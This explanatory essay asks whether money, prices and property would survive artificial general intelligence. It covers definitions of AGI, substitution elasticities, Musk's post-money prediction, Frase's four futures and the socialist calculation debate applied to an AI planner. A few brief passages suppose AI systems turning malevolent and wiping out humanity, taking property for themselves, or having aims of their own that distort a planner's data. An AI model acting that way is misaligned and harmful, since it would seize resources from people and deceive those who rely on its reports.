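# Would Money, Markets and Property Survive Artificial General Intelligence?

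## What money, markets and property do, and what AGI would change

Money, markets and private property are the main institutions through which modern societies decide what to produce and who gets it. Most people take part in them by selling their labour. Wages pay for food and rent, taxes on wages fund much of what governments do, and savings from wages pay for pensions and houses. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people now do for pay and, with capable robots, the physical work too. AGI would remove the need for that labour, but it would not by itself abolish banks, prices or title deeds. Economists, socialists and AI researchers have each approached the question of what would happen to these institutions from their own perspective, often using the same words for different things.

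### What counts as AGI

One difficulty is that definitions of AGI differ. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, memory and visual processing. The paper calls this human-level AI, as distinct from "economy-level" AI. A system could score 100 percent without a tax lawyer's specialised knowledge, and the score does not predict how much work firms would automate. OpenAI's charter uses an economic test, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) requires human-level performance across all intellectual tasks and assumes that robots able to do any physical job will soon follow.

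The economic test is the useful one for questions about wages and property, because a machine that can pass an adult's exams but can't do an adult's job doesn't displace any workers. It also helps in assessing claims that AGI is already here. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test. Researchers have no generally accepted test either. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser talked to one researcher who dates AGI to the first large language models and to others who think today's systems still fall short.

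Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that the new models had designed three working electronic devices from scratch and had put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. But Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met the group's standard for an employee.

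Superintelligence is a further step: AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain.

### Money, prices, property and capitalism

Economists usually say money has three functions. It is a medium of exchange, so a baker who wants shoes doesn't have to find a shoemaker who wants bread. It is a unit of account, so a firm can add up the costs of steel, rent and electricity and see whether its product is worth more than what went into it. It is also a store of value, so someone can work this year and spend the earnings in thirty years. Different assets can serve different functions. In a country with very high inflation, people may quote rents in dollars, pay for groceries in local notes and save in gold.

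Nearly all money today is fiat money, which no one will redeem for gold or any other commodity. People accept it because others do and because the state takes it for taxes. Money is useful for exchange only if somebody has what the buyer lacks, for accounting only if resources are scarce enough to be worth comparing, and for saving only if people trust that somebody will still hand over real goods for it decades from now. AGI could weaken one of these conditions without affecting the others.

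A price is the rate at which people can trade money for a thing. It rations the thing among those who want it and changes what people do. When a large copper mine floods, copper becomes more expensive, so builders switch to aluminium where they can and other mines produce more, though few of them need to know about the flood. Prices can do all this without human labour, as long as the good is scarce, meaning that people would want more of it than there is if it were free.

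A property right is an enforced claim to use a thing, exclude others from it and sell it. A deed to a house is valuable only to the extent that courts and police will enforce it.

An economy is capitalist, in the usual sense, when private owners hold most of the productive capital (factories, data centres, robots, software), markets allocate it, and most people live by selling their labour. These elements can exist separately. The Soviet Union had money without capitalism. It paid workers in roubles and charged them prices in shops, but the state owned the factories and planners decided what they made, an arrangement economists call a command economy. Planners also held many prices below the level at which supply would have met demand, so a shopper with enough roubles might still need to queue for hours or know someone who worked in the shop. Money therefore gave people less power to obtain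 goods than it did in the West. Markets without wage labour are older. A district of farmers who own their land and sell grain at a fair has property, prices and money, but hardly any employees.

AGI directly threatens the selling of labour. Private ownership and markets could survive, at least at first, and whether the result would still be capitalism depends partly on how the word is defined. In the essay *Four Futures*, the socialist writer Frase (2011) follows Marx in treating capital as inseparable from wage labour, so that an economy of owners and robots would be a different system, though perhaps just as unequal. Anyone who defines capitalism by private ownership and markets alone would call the same economy capitalist.

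### Spending when one thing becomes plentiful

If machines make one kind of good a hundred times more plentiful while the supply of another, such as land by the sea, stays fixed, whether people spend more or less of their money on the plentiful good depends on how easily one replaces the other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which people shift the relative quantities they buy when the relative price changes by one percent.

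In the standard model, where σ is constant, the price of good A relative to good B falls as A becomes relatively plentiful, in proportion to (quantity of A ÷ quantity of B)^(−1/σ). Spending is price times quantity. Multiplying that relative price by the relative quantity adds 1 to the exponent, and since 1 − 1/σ equals (σ−1)/σ, the rule is:

relative spending on A and B changes in proportion to (relative quantity)^((σ−1)/σ)

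A hundredfold rise in the relative quantity of A then works out as follows.

| σ | Price of A relative to B | Spending on A relative to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls to 1/10,000 | falls to 1/100 |
| 1 | falls to 1/100 | does not change |
| 2 | falls to 1/10 | rises tenfold |

When σ is below 1, the two goods are gross complements. As one becomes abundant, its price falls faster than its quantity grows, so its share of spending shrinks and people spend more on whatever is still scarce. Food has behaved roughly like this. As farming became more productive, households in rich countries did not spend all the savings on more food, and food's share of their budgets shrank. When σ is above 1, the goods are gross substitutes, and buyers take so much more of the cheaper good that its share of spending grows. The model is a simplification, since σ may itself change when quantities change a hundredfold,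 but many disagreements about AGI are about whether σ will be above or below 1.

The rule works for inputs as well as goods. If A is the work of machines and B the work of people, spending on A is the income of machine owners and spending on B is workers' wages. Korinek gives the extreme case using three formulas for total output Y, in which A now stands for the level of technology and F for the way inputs combine. Before industry, Y = A·F(T, L). Output came from land T and labour L, land was the scarce factor, and populations grew until an extra worker earned bare subsistence. In the industrial age, Y = A·F(K, L). Capital K could grow much faster than the population, so labour became the scarce factor and average pay rose to about twenty times subsistence. With AGI, Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M is computing power and robots.

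The argument depends on the sum L + M, which assumes that a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker. σ between them is then infinite, and the exponent in the rule becomes 1. If machines do 99 units of work for every unit that people do, people receive one hundredth of all the pay for work, and no employer pays a person more than the machine would cost. The assumption would fail for some jobs if patients insisted on a human nurse or parishioners on a human priest, and how much of this work there would be is an open question.

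### How far apart the outcomes lie

A chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas is often used to show the range of possibilities. Wynne and Derr's *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (June 2025) plots US output per person since 1870, which grew about 1.9 percent a year through two world wars and the Great Depression, and extends it to 2050 under four scenarios. The first continues the trend. The second adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years, which leaves output about 3 percent above trend, or a few thousand dollars per person by 2050. The other two assume a technological singularity, in which AI surpasses human intelligence and sets off rapid, unpredictable change. In the benign version, machines learn to produce everything, scarcity ends and the line rises steeply. In the other, machines turn malevolent, humanity dies out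 and the line falls to zero, according to Moneywise's description of the chart.

The extreme lines are best read as marking the ends of the range, not as forecasts. Wynne and Derr labelled them hypothetical and saw little empirical evidence for putting much weight on either. They found the scenario with the extra 0.3 points more reasonable. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, objected that the two lines are not based on any model, regression or spreadsheet. That is fair, although it is hard to see what data a regression could use for an event without precedent.

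Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) modeled three scenarios to 2030 in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the extreme one, growth reaches 15 percent a year, which would double output in about five years, compared with about 37 years at 1.9 percent. Even in the extreme scenario, AI performs just under half of today's cognitive work, which is well short of AGI.

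Output per person doesn't show who gets the output. It could rise by the same amount whether everyone lived like a millionaire or a few thousand owners had nearly all of it. Frase's essay is useful here because it assumes full automation and considers whether energy and raw materials are abundant, and whether people live as equals or under an elite.

| | Abundance | Scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Communism: material goods are free | Socialism: everyone gets a ration of resources |
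| Hierarchy | Rentism: owners charge for what machines could copy freely | Exterminism: the rich wall themselves off from people they no longer need |

Money and property have different roles in each scenario. Under communism nobody needs a wage, but esteem is still scarce. Frase cites a Cory Doctorow novel whose characters collect "whuffie", a running score of other people's goodwill that determines who is in charge. Whuffie can become concentrated among a few people, much as capital does.

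Rentism combines the same technology with different laws. A machine can make any object, but people may use it only under licence, paying a fee to whoever owns the design of each thing they make. Intellectual property makes this possible because it gives owners more control than ordinary ownership does. In a comparison that Frase takes from the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine, someone who makes a cup of coffee may drink it or sell it, but may not sell it and then dictate how the buyer drinks it. Copyright gives its owner roughly that power over buyers. The system's weakness is that customers without wages cannot pay the fees. Owners as a group would gain from a tax that returned money to customers, but each owner would prefer that the others paid it.

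In the socialist case, machines do the work but the planet cannot supply unlimited inputs. Everyone has a right to an equal income, which buys energy and materials rather than other people's labour. People may trade one kind of permit for another, so prices and even markets survive under a plan, much as they do when a government caps carbon emissions and lets firms trade the allowances. Under exterminism, workers lose the protection they had under capitalism because owners no longer need them. An elite short of resources might first buy off the rest of the population, then retreat behind walls, and finally resort to killing.

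Frase presents all four as ideal types with many points in between, and a real society could fall into several cells at once, with films and medicines nearly free but land as expensive as ever. People also stay in charge in all four. The grid has no cell for AI systems that take property for themselves, or for the extinction that the Dallas chart includes.

### Three questions about money

People who argue about money after AGI are often answering different questions. One is whether money will exist at all. It will if some things stay scarce and people want to trade them, and these conditions are easy to meet.

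Money could continue to exist but stop mattering to most people. Elon Musk's prediction that money will become irrelevant is easier to defend in this sense than as a claim that it will disappear. If food, housing and medicine were free, people could still use money to buy beachfront plots and old paintings, but most might go months without thinking about it. Under rentism, money would matter more than it does now, because a person with no wage and no licences to rent out would have no way to get it.

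The remaining question is whether what people own today will keep its value. It might not, even if the answer to the other two questions is yes. In November 1923 Germany introduced a new currency at a rate of one to a trillion old marks. Germans used money before and after the change, and it mattered intensely to them, but savings in marks had become worthless, while people who owned land or factories still had them. Similarly, in the grid's socialist future, permits would circulate as a kind of money and everyone would depend on them, but a share certificate from 2026 would buy extra permits only if the government of the day chose to honour it.

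## Whether abundance would make money unnecessary

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, is the best-known advocate of the view that money will lose its purpose. In July 2026 he told The Economist that money would no longer matter in 2036. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the core of his reasoning: "What do you want money for? You want money for goods and services".

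1. People want money only for the goods and services it buys.
2. AI and robots will make more goods and services than people can consume.

If both claims are true, nobody has a reason to want money. A further claim is that machines will reach this point within ten years. In the interview transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk expects an age in which "anyone can have anything they can think of", barring a disaster such as a global nuclear war. But that can't hold when two people each want the same house for themselves.

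Musk had given a slightly different version on the podcast People by WTF in late 2025, calling money "a database for labor allocation" that a world of capable robots would no longer need (quoted in Royle 2025, *Bad luck, six-figure earners*). Money does keep track of labour, in that wages give people claims on other people's work. But a farmer who buys a field or a company that bids for a copper deposit is paying mostly for something nobody made. Those payments would still have a purpose if nobody worked.

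Musk also expects governments to pay people a "universal high income". According to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* (July 2026), he wants them to "issue people cheques", partly because he thinks falling prices will be a bigger problem than rising ones. These cheques would be useful only if people still had to pay for things. He may mean them for the years before abundance is complete, but money would matter a great deal then to anyone without a wage.

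### What people want money for

The first premise fairly describes everyday shopping, but people also save money in case they fall ill or lose their job. This is a weak objection to Musk, because a family that could count on free medicine and housing would have less to save for.

A more serious objection is that people want control as well as things to consume. Musk himself holds more than 80 percent of SpaceX's voting shares, and he told The Economist that the purpose is to make sure the company builds a colony on Mars, even at the expense of short-term profits. People with large projects want command over land, energy and factories, and their projects compete. If a Mars colony counts as a "good", the first premise survives, but the second becomes much harder to believe, because there is no obvious point at which someone building a colony has more steel and rocket fuel than they can use.

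### Whether people can have enough

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes asked whether human wants have a limit. He distinguished absolute needs from relative ones. People feel absolute needs, such as food and warmth, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only because meeting those needs lifts them above others. Keynes thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, in the sense that they would rather spend their energy on something else. But he thought relative needs might be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they".

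Keynes predicted that living standards in advancing countries would rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years, and that people might work three hours a day, or fifteen hours a week, mainly to keep themselves content. His forecast of output was good. At 1.9 percent a year, the long-run US rate, output per person grows about sixfold in 96 years. But working hours have not fallen as far as he predicted.

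This is some evidence against satiation, but it is weaker than it looks. People may work long hours because they want more than Keynes expected, but they may also do so because rents have risen with incomes, few employers offer fifteen-hour jobs, or their own pay has not risen sixfold. Musk is also talking about increases far larger than sixfold.

The case for satiation is stronger for particular goods than for consumption as a whole. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla discusses several in his 2024 essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* If automation cut the cost of medical care by 90 percent, patients would have to consume ten times as much of it to keep US spending on doctors' pay at about $350 billion. Khosla thinks they wouldn't, because people won't break more bones when orthopaedic care is cheap, though they might want more preventive care and therapy. A company wouldn't buy ten times as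 many audits either, since regulators determine how many it needs. Films and games could become far more varied, but people would still have only 24 hours a day to spend on them.

Machines cannot satisfy relative needs for everyone. People value some goods, such as a first prize or the best view in town, because others lack them or rank below their owners. Economists call these goods positional. Robots could build ten thousand houses with sea views, but only one house could have the best view.

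*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as machines meet more needs, people will spend more on status, provenance (knowing where a thing came from) and goods that involve a human being. On this account, people pay extra for live theatre and handmade goods because nobody can mass-produce them, and proof that a person took part could become a luxury. This is a guess about future tastes, though people already pay more for a hand-thrown mug than for a similar factory-made one.

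### What would stay scarce

Post-scarcity means that goods are so plentiful that nobody has to ration them. Most people who use the term mean a partial version, in which food, clothing and most manufactured goods are free or nearly free, but some other things are not. Musk's conclusion, taken literally, requires complete post-scarcity.

Fredrik NG Andersson, an economist at Lund University in Sweden, replied to Musk in October 2026 that the idea deserves to be taken seriously (Gudmundsson, 2026, *Kan AI utmana pengars betydelse?*, "Can AI challenge the importance of money?"). Andersson says money is largely an answer to scarcity, and if technology radically reduced scarcity, people would no longer need money to determine how much they may consume. But robots that can build millions of homes cannot make more land in central Stockholm, London or New York. Not everyone who wants a beachfront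 plot, a Van Gogh or a particular vintage of wine can have one. People's time and attention would also stay limited, since a child's own father, unlike an AI tutor, can't teach a million children at once.

Andersson adds energy and minerals to the list. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, and robots need metals, semiconductors and batteries. Unlike Van Goghs, these are things machines could supply more of. Khosla thinks AI will find lithium, cobalt and copper faster than people use them, and he is betting on fusion power. Sunlight brings the Earth thousands of times as much energy as people now consume. But if output rose a hundredfold and each unit took as much energy as it does today, production would need more than one percent of that sunlight, even before losses in solar panels. Energy could become very cheap for households, but it could still be worth charging someone who wants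 to run a billion robots.

Computing power is a less certain case. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song 2026) models two situations. In the first, producers combine chips with other inputs, and people want only a fixed amount of the product. As the technology improves, producers need less of every input to make that amount, and the rent that chip owners earn falls from 64 units to almost nothing, even though the number of chips stays the same. In the second, chips put a hard limit on production, people want more than the limit allows, and the owners' rent rises from about 446 units to 607. The units are arbitrary and the numbers come from simulations, but they illustrate that a fixed stock of chips keeps computing expensive only if demand keeps reaching the limit.

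### When robot output rises a hundredfold

Suppose people spend 90 percent of their money on robot-made goods and 10 percent on beachfront plots, whose number is fixed. Robot output then rises a hundredfold.

Spending on robot goods starts at nine times spending on plots. This ratio is then multiplied by 100^((σ−1)/σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. If σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls from 9 to 0.09 and plots take 1/1.09, or about 92 percent, of all spending. If σ = 2, the exponent is 0.5, so the ratio rises to 90 and plots take 1/91, or about 1 percent.

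The last column of the table is for a family whose income is a constant fraction of everything the robots make, so its income in robot goods also rises a hundredfold. The column gives the new cost of a plot that used to cost the family one year's income.

| σ | Share of spending on plots | Robot goods that buy one plot | Cost of a plot that used to take one year's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rises from 10% to about 92% | 10,000 times as many | 100 years' income |
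| 1 | stays at 10% | 100 times as many | one year's income |
| 2 | falls to about 1% | 10 times as many | about five weeks' income |

In every row, a plot costs more robot goods than before. With σ = 2, people mostly don't mind, because other robot-made pleasures are nearly as good as a beach, and the family could buy a plot quite easily. With σ = 0.5, the same family has a hundred times as many clothes, meals and gadgets but almost no chance of living by the sea. Robots have not created any more beach, and in both cases more people want a plot than there are plots. Sellers can therefore still charge for plots, and who gets one still depends on money.

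The example also shows a tension in Musk's argument. If people get more robot goods than they can consume, one more is worth almost nothing to them and they will not accept it in place of a plot, which is what a low σ means. So the better the second premise holds for robot goods, the larger the share of spending that goes to things robots can't make. In the limit, robot goods are free and people spend all their money on those other things. Money would lose its purpose only if people also had enough of the fixed goods.

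Even a 92 percent share is compatible with the weaker reading of Musk's prediction, in which money survives but most people rarely think about it.

Song's model treats the same problem more completely, because it also tracks where people's incomes come from. People in it consume an automated good, a good in fixed supply, and a basic resource (energy, for instance) that they can either use directly or feed into automated production. After paying for the automated good, they divide what is left between the fixed good and the basic resource in a constant ratio, β to γ. If M is the total amount of the resource and qX is total spending on the automated good, then:

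rent on the fixed good = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

Since M does not change, the rent rises if and only if spending on the automated good falls. A price close to zero does not guarantee this, because people may buy so much more of the good that they spend as much as before. The outcome depends on how quickly people tire of the good, which Song measures as the percentage by which the value of an extra unit falls when consumption rises one percent. The fixed good becomes more expensive if this measure is above 1 and cheaper if it is below 1. In Song's simulations, the fixed good's price rises by 7.1 units when the measure is 1.8, stays the same at 1, and falls by 3.7 units at 0.6.

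The simple result depends on strong assumptions, including a single fixed good and competition that holds the price of automated goods to their cost. But it does suggest what economists should measure if AI makes legal advice or software much cheaper. Whether people's total spending on it rises or falls is a better guide to future rents than the price is.

### Goods that are already free

Air is free in most places because everyone can breathe at once and leave plenty for others, so nobody could sell it or bothers to hoard it. For Musk to be right, everything would have to be this plentiful. Where breathable or clean air is scarce, people do pay for it. Divers pay for tanks, and people pay more for a flat that is not next to a motorway.

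Wikipedia is free for another reason. One person reading an article doesn't stop anyone else from reading it, and sending an extra copy costs almost nothing. Donors still pay for the servers and engineers, and volunteers give their time, but machines could in principle do the work of both the engineers and the volunteers. Lessons, films, software and medical advice could become free in the same way, and Musk's argument is strongest for goods like these.

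Even abundant goods can carry a price if the law allows someone to charge for them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that owners may earn rents from proprietary data or from legal control over AI models even when the models' output is abundant, and describes price as a "shadow of residual scarcity and institutional power". In Frase's rentist future, an extreme version of this, people pay a licence fee for things that machines could copy freely.

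### Who gets the best house

Some fiction describes societies without money in detail, and a good test of them is to ask who would get the best house. In *Star Trek*, humans on Earth have given up money, and machines called replicators turn energy into food and objects on request. But a replicator can't make a vineyard in France. The family of Jean-Luc Picard, a starship captain, has one because they inherited it. On his ship, Picard has better quarters than a junior officer because of his rank. Inheritance and rank are both ways of rationing scarce things, and neither is obviously fairer than charging a price.

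Musk's preferred model is the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Vastly intelligent AIs run it, and people have no money and no property beyond personal keepsakes. Banks deals with the shortage of good land mainly by having the AIs build more of it, on artificial rings in space with many times the surface area of the Earth, so anyone who wants a house on a cliff can have one. This works for nearly every wish except for a particular place or a particular person's company. In *Look to Windward*, a concert has too few places, and people who otherwise never need to trade start exchanging favours for tickets.

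A society could also allocate the best house by lottery, run a waiting list, let people take turns, or ask an AI to choose. A lottery gives everyone the same chance, but the winner may care less about the house than some of the losers do. If the rules allow the winner to swap it for something else, people will look for a convenient unit for comparing offers, and that unit will do much of what money does. If the rules forbid swaps, somebody has to enforce the ban.

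Song also considers giving everyone points that they can spend only on the fixed good and can't give away. Each person's share of the good then equals their share of the points. If everyone has the same number of points, everyone gets equal access, but a person who dislikes the sea gets as much beach as one who loves it, and the two can't trade. A market would let them trade, but it would also give more beach to people who had inherited more wealth. Neither system is always better in the model, and which one is better depends partly on whether the people with the most to spend also own most of the fixed good.

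People care a good deal about similar exceptions, such as a place at a favourite school, a flat near their children or an hour with a trusted doctor. The single house may still be a trivial exception for most people.

### Khosla's proviso and the date

Musk reasons from how much machines produce to what each person can have, but producing enough of something doesn't ensure that everyone gets it. Farmers already grow enough food for everyone alive, yet hundreds of millions of people are still hungry. Khosla raised this problem in a reply to Musk on X, writing that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". In his essay he warns that wealth could concentrate at the top while most people's work loses its value, and he proposes redistributing income, perhaps through a basic income, to prevent this.

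Khosla himself does not seem to expect money to disappear. Fortune (2026) reported his prediction that by 2040 an income of $10,000 could buy more than $100,000 does today. A person with $10,000 would then still be much better off than a person with nothing.

Andersson compares Musk with Karl Marx, who also imagined that markets and money would eventually lose their function. Marx wanted common ownership of the means of production to bring this about, whereas Musk expects private companies to do it by accumulating AI and robots. Andersson thinks the real link between them is the question of who receives the output, which technology can't settle.

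Some critics of Khosla's post objected that police officers, doctors and nurses won't work for free, but in the world Musk describes, machines can do their jobs. The ten-year timetable is easier to dispute, partly because that is a short time to change who owns land. The economist Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania also told Fortune (2026) that robots remain expensive and hard to scale even as AI gets cheaper. Robots that build robots could change that quickly. Andersson's doubts would remain, since he expects adoption to differ between parts of the world and law and politics to move more slowly than the machines.

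### OpenAI's warning to investors

The idea that AGI could upset the role of money has also appeared in a legal notice. For some years, OpenAI's website warned potential investors in its for-profit company that they could lose everything and would be wise to think of their investment as a kind of donation, since nobody could be sure "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". heise online's *Investments are donations* took the uncertainty about money to be the reason for the warning. The notice also had more ordinary reasons. It stated that the company might never make a profit and that its mission came first, and the company's structure at the time limited investors' returns, with any surplus going to the nonprofit that controlled it.

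OpenAI was admitting uncertainty and did not predict that money would disappear. The warning did not deter investors much. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* reported it alongside a funding round, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, that valued OpenAI at $300 billion.

OpenAI changed its structure on October 28, 2025, and the page describing that structure no longer includes the warning. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own ordinary stock that rises in value with the company. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 percent stake, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant that gives it additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in 2040, which is four years after Musk expects money to stop mattering.

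## Whether an AI planner could replace markets and prices

A lottery or a waiting list can determine who gets a scarce house without anyone paying for it. If one AI system decided who got every good and what every factory made, people might have no use for money even though land, energy and metals were still scarce. This would be a command economy run by an AI, and economists have argued since 1920 about whether the planners of such an economy can make sensible decisions.

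### The socialist calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the argument in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He imagined a state that owns every mine and factory and gives people coupons for consumer goods. Teetotallers would swap their beer coupons for something else. If five cigarettes traded for one cigar, the coupon office would have to use that rate, or some people would get less than their fair share. Mises therefore expected money to survive among consumers. He objected that the state would own all the steel, coal, machines and other goods used in production and never sell any, so they would have no prices and planners could not calculate what a project cost.

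Mises's example was a new railway. It would make transport cheaper, but building it would use up iron, coal, machines and labour. A private company can compare the savings and the costs in money. Mises argued that planners with only lists of physical quantities could make no more than a vague estimate. Some socialists wanted to count everything in hours of labour instead, but he showed that this ignores how scarce materials are. Suppose one product takes 8 hours of work and two units of a raw material, another takes 9 hours and one unit, and each unit takes an hour to extract. Both count as 10 hours, although the first uses twice as much of a material that may be running out. Under socialism, he wrote, "The wheels will turn, but will run to no effect." He allowed an exception for an economy in which nothing ever changes, because planners could keep copying the last pattern that a market had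 produced.

Other economists had already shown that the right prices for a socialist economy are the solution to a set of simultaneous equations. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins replied that nobody could solve thousands of equations at once. In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange answered that a planning board could find the prices without solving the equations. It could announce prices, tell state managers to produce as cheaply as they could, and then raise the price of whatever ran short and lower the price of whatever piled up. Lange's 1967 essay *The Computer and the Market* gave a simpler answer, "so what's the trouble?", because he thought a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He now saw the market as a slow computing device from before the electronic age that caused booms and slumps on the way to a solution. But he admitted that some economies might be too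 complex for any computer, and he would have kept the market for those.

By then, Hayek had argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the real difficulty is gathering the numbers to put into the equations, because they are scattered among millions of people. He considered solving the equations a matter of logic.

These economists were partly discussing different problems. A planner has to compute a plan, gather the data for it, learn what people want, and give people reasons to carry it out. AGI would help more with some of these tasks than with others.

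### Prices in a plan without money

Suppose an AI planner has 110 units of electricity, and nothing else it needs is scarce. A bicycle takes 2 units and a lamp takes 1. People value each extra item less than the one before. When they have x bicycles, one more is worth 60 − x points to them, and when they have y lamps, one more is worth 40 − y points. The planner wants the highest total value it can get from its electricity:

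2x + y = 110

In the best plan, the last unit of electricity adds the same value in both uses, because otherwise the planner could do better by moving some from one to the other. If λ is that value, then:

60 − x = 2λ and 40 − y = λ

Substituting x = 60 − 2λ and y = 40 − λ into the electricity limit gives 160 − 5λ = 110, so λ = 10. The planner makes 40 bicycles and 30 lamps.

Economists call λ the shadow price of electricity. It is how much total value would rise per extra unit if the planner had slightly more electricity. A bicycle has a shadow price of 20 points and a lamp 10. Nobody pays these prices, but the planner needs them. If an engineer proposes a kiln that would use 5 units of electricity to make pots worth 40 points, the planner should refuse, because those 5 units are worth about 50 points elsewhere.

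| Electricity | Bicycles | Lamps | Shadow price of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 135 | 50 | 35 | 5 |
| 160 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

With 160 units of electricity, people have all the bicycles and lamps they want, and electricity has no price. This is a small example of the abundance Musk describes. Without such abundance, a good plan contains prices.

Starting in 1939, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out how to find such values for many goods at once. Mises had granted that planners might value a machine by working out what people would lose without it, but he did not believe they could express all such values in a common unit. Kantorovich's method does this, so Mises was wrong to think that only owners who trade with each other can produce prices for machines and steel. Hayek accepted a version of this point, writing that even a single mind that knew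 everything about a small economy would need "rates of equivalence" between its resources, or it would have to rethink the whole plan after every small change.

An AI planner could therefore abolish money and still use shadow prices in its calculations. People can't earn, save or inherit a shadow price. A house by the sea might have a very high one, but its former owner would receive nothing for it.

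### Computing the plan

The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how long it would take to compute a plan for a whole country in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). Linear programming is the mathematics of getting the most out of limited resources when every relationship is a straight line. For the best methods Shalizi knew of, the guaranteed limit on the number of arithmetic steps is proportional to:

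(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

Here n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of limits on them, and ε is the error the planner will accept. If m grows along with n, the number of steps grows as n^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. Accepting a larger error barely reduces the time, because ε appears only inside a logarithm.

The Soviet Union of 1983 had about 12 million distinct products. A desktop computer in 2012 could solve a planning problem of that size in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously rounds down to one second. But a plan also has to specify where each product goes, so a winter coat in Smolensk counts separately from the same coat in Moscow. With a thousand locations there are 12 billion quantities, and the calculation takes about 30 billion seconds, or a thousand years. Setting only the prices and letting firms decide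 the rest would not help, because finding the right prices is, as far as anyone knows, as hard as finding the plan.

Much of this obstacle may already be gone. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips does very roughly a billion times as many operations per second as a desktop did in 2012. If the small problem took the desktop 200 seconds, the large one would take it about 200,000 years, and the data centre about two hours. The two-hour estimate is too optimistic, because AI chips work at lower precision and a linear programme doesn't divide neatly among them. But the formula gives the worst case. A bakery uses only a few dozen of the 12 million products, and solvers can save computation by exploiting such sparsity. Shalizi doubted that this would help enough, because all production needs labour and so every part of the plan affects every other. With AGI, electricity and computing power would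 link the parts in the same way. A plan that distinguished a million combinations of place and date, instead of a thousand places, would also need 10²¹ times as much computation as the original problem.

Fixed costs are harder to plan for. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and most of its fuel whether it carries one passenger or two hundred, and the planner can't schedule half a flight. No known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly. But markets don't handle fixed costs perfectly either, which is one reason monopolies exist, so an AI planner would only need to do better than companies do.

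In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-discovered algorithm for linear programming that is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps has a modest bound that doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counted finding such an algorithm among the two big open problems in optimization. But an algorithm can't supply missing data, find out what people want or give anyone a reason to follow the plan.

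### Gathering the data

Hayek had in mind the knowledge of a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, an estate agent who knows which flats will be free next week, or a foreman who knows that a machine is idle. A central office that collects only statistics can't use such facts, because statisticians lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter. Later economists in Hayek's tradition also stressed tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't put into words. For example, an experienced welder may know that a joint is wrong without being able to say why.

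AGI would weaken this argument a good deal. If robots do the work, the foreman is a machine too and can report the idle equipment at once and in full detail. The skill that a human welder can't put into a manual would be part of a robot's software, which engineers can copy into a million other robots.

Some knowledge comes only from trying things, such as whether a new alloy will crack or a new dish will sell. An AI planner could run its own experiments, perhaps more than companies do. But it might back one approach where a hundred rival firms would have tried a hundred different ones, unless its designers made it experiment widely.

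People also hide what they know. A Soviet factory manager who admitted that the plant could produce more would get a higher target the next year, so managers had a reason to lie. Planners can allow for random errors in the data, but Shalizi considers such lying a more serious problem and knows of no good mathematical remedy for it. If honest robots ran the factories, most of the lying would stop. The planner would still face the problem where people ran the mines or workshops, or where AI systems had aims of their own.

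### Learning what people want

In the bicycle example, the planner already knew that the next bicycle was worth 60 − x points. In reality somebody has to decide how many nappies are worth one towel. Kantorovich avoided the question by fixing the proportions in advance, say three nappies for every towel, and producing as many such bundles as possible, but somebody still has to choose the proportions. Citizens can't vote on 12 million products, and Shalizi points out that if they vote on a summary, officials have to fill in the details, which are also matters of taste.

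AGI might help a planner most by giving everyone an AI assistant that could learn their tastes in great detail and pass them on to the planner.

But people would have reasons to mislead the planner. If it gives the flat with the sea view to whoever wants it most and asks everyone to rate their desire out of ten, anyone who wants it will say ten. The planner could instead give each person 100 points a year to spend on everything. Claiming the flat would then leave them fewer points for holidays and concert tickets, so they would have a reason to be honest about how much they want it. But this would bring back consumer prices and something much like money, as Mises expected.

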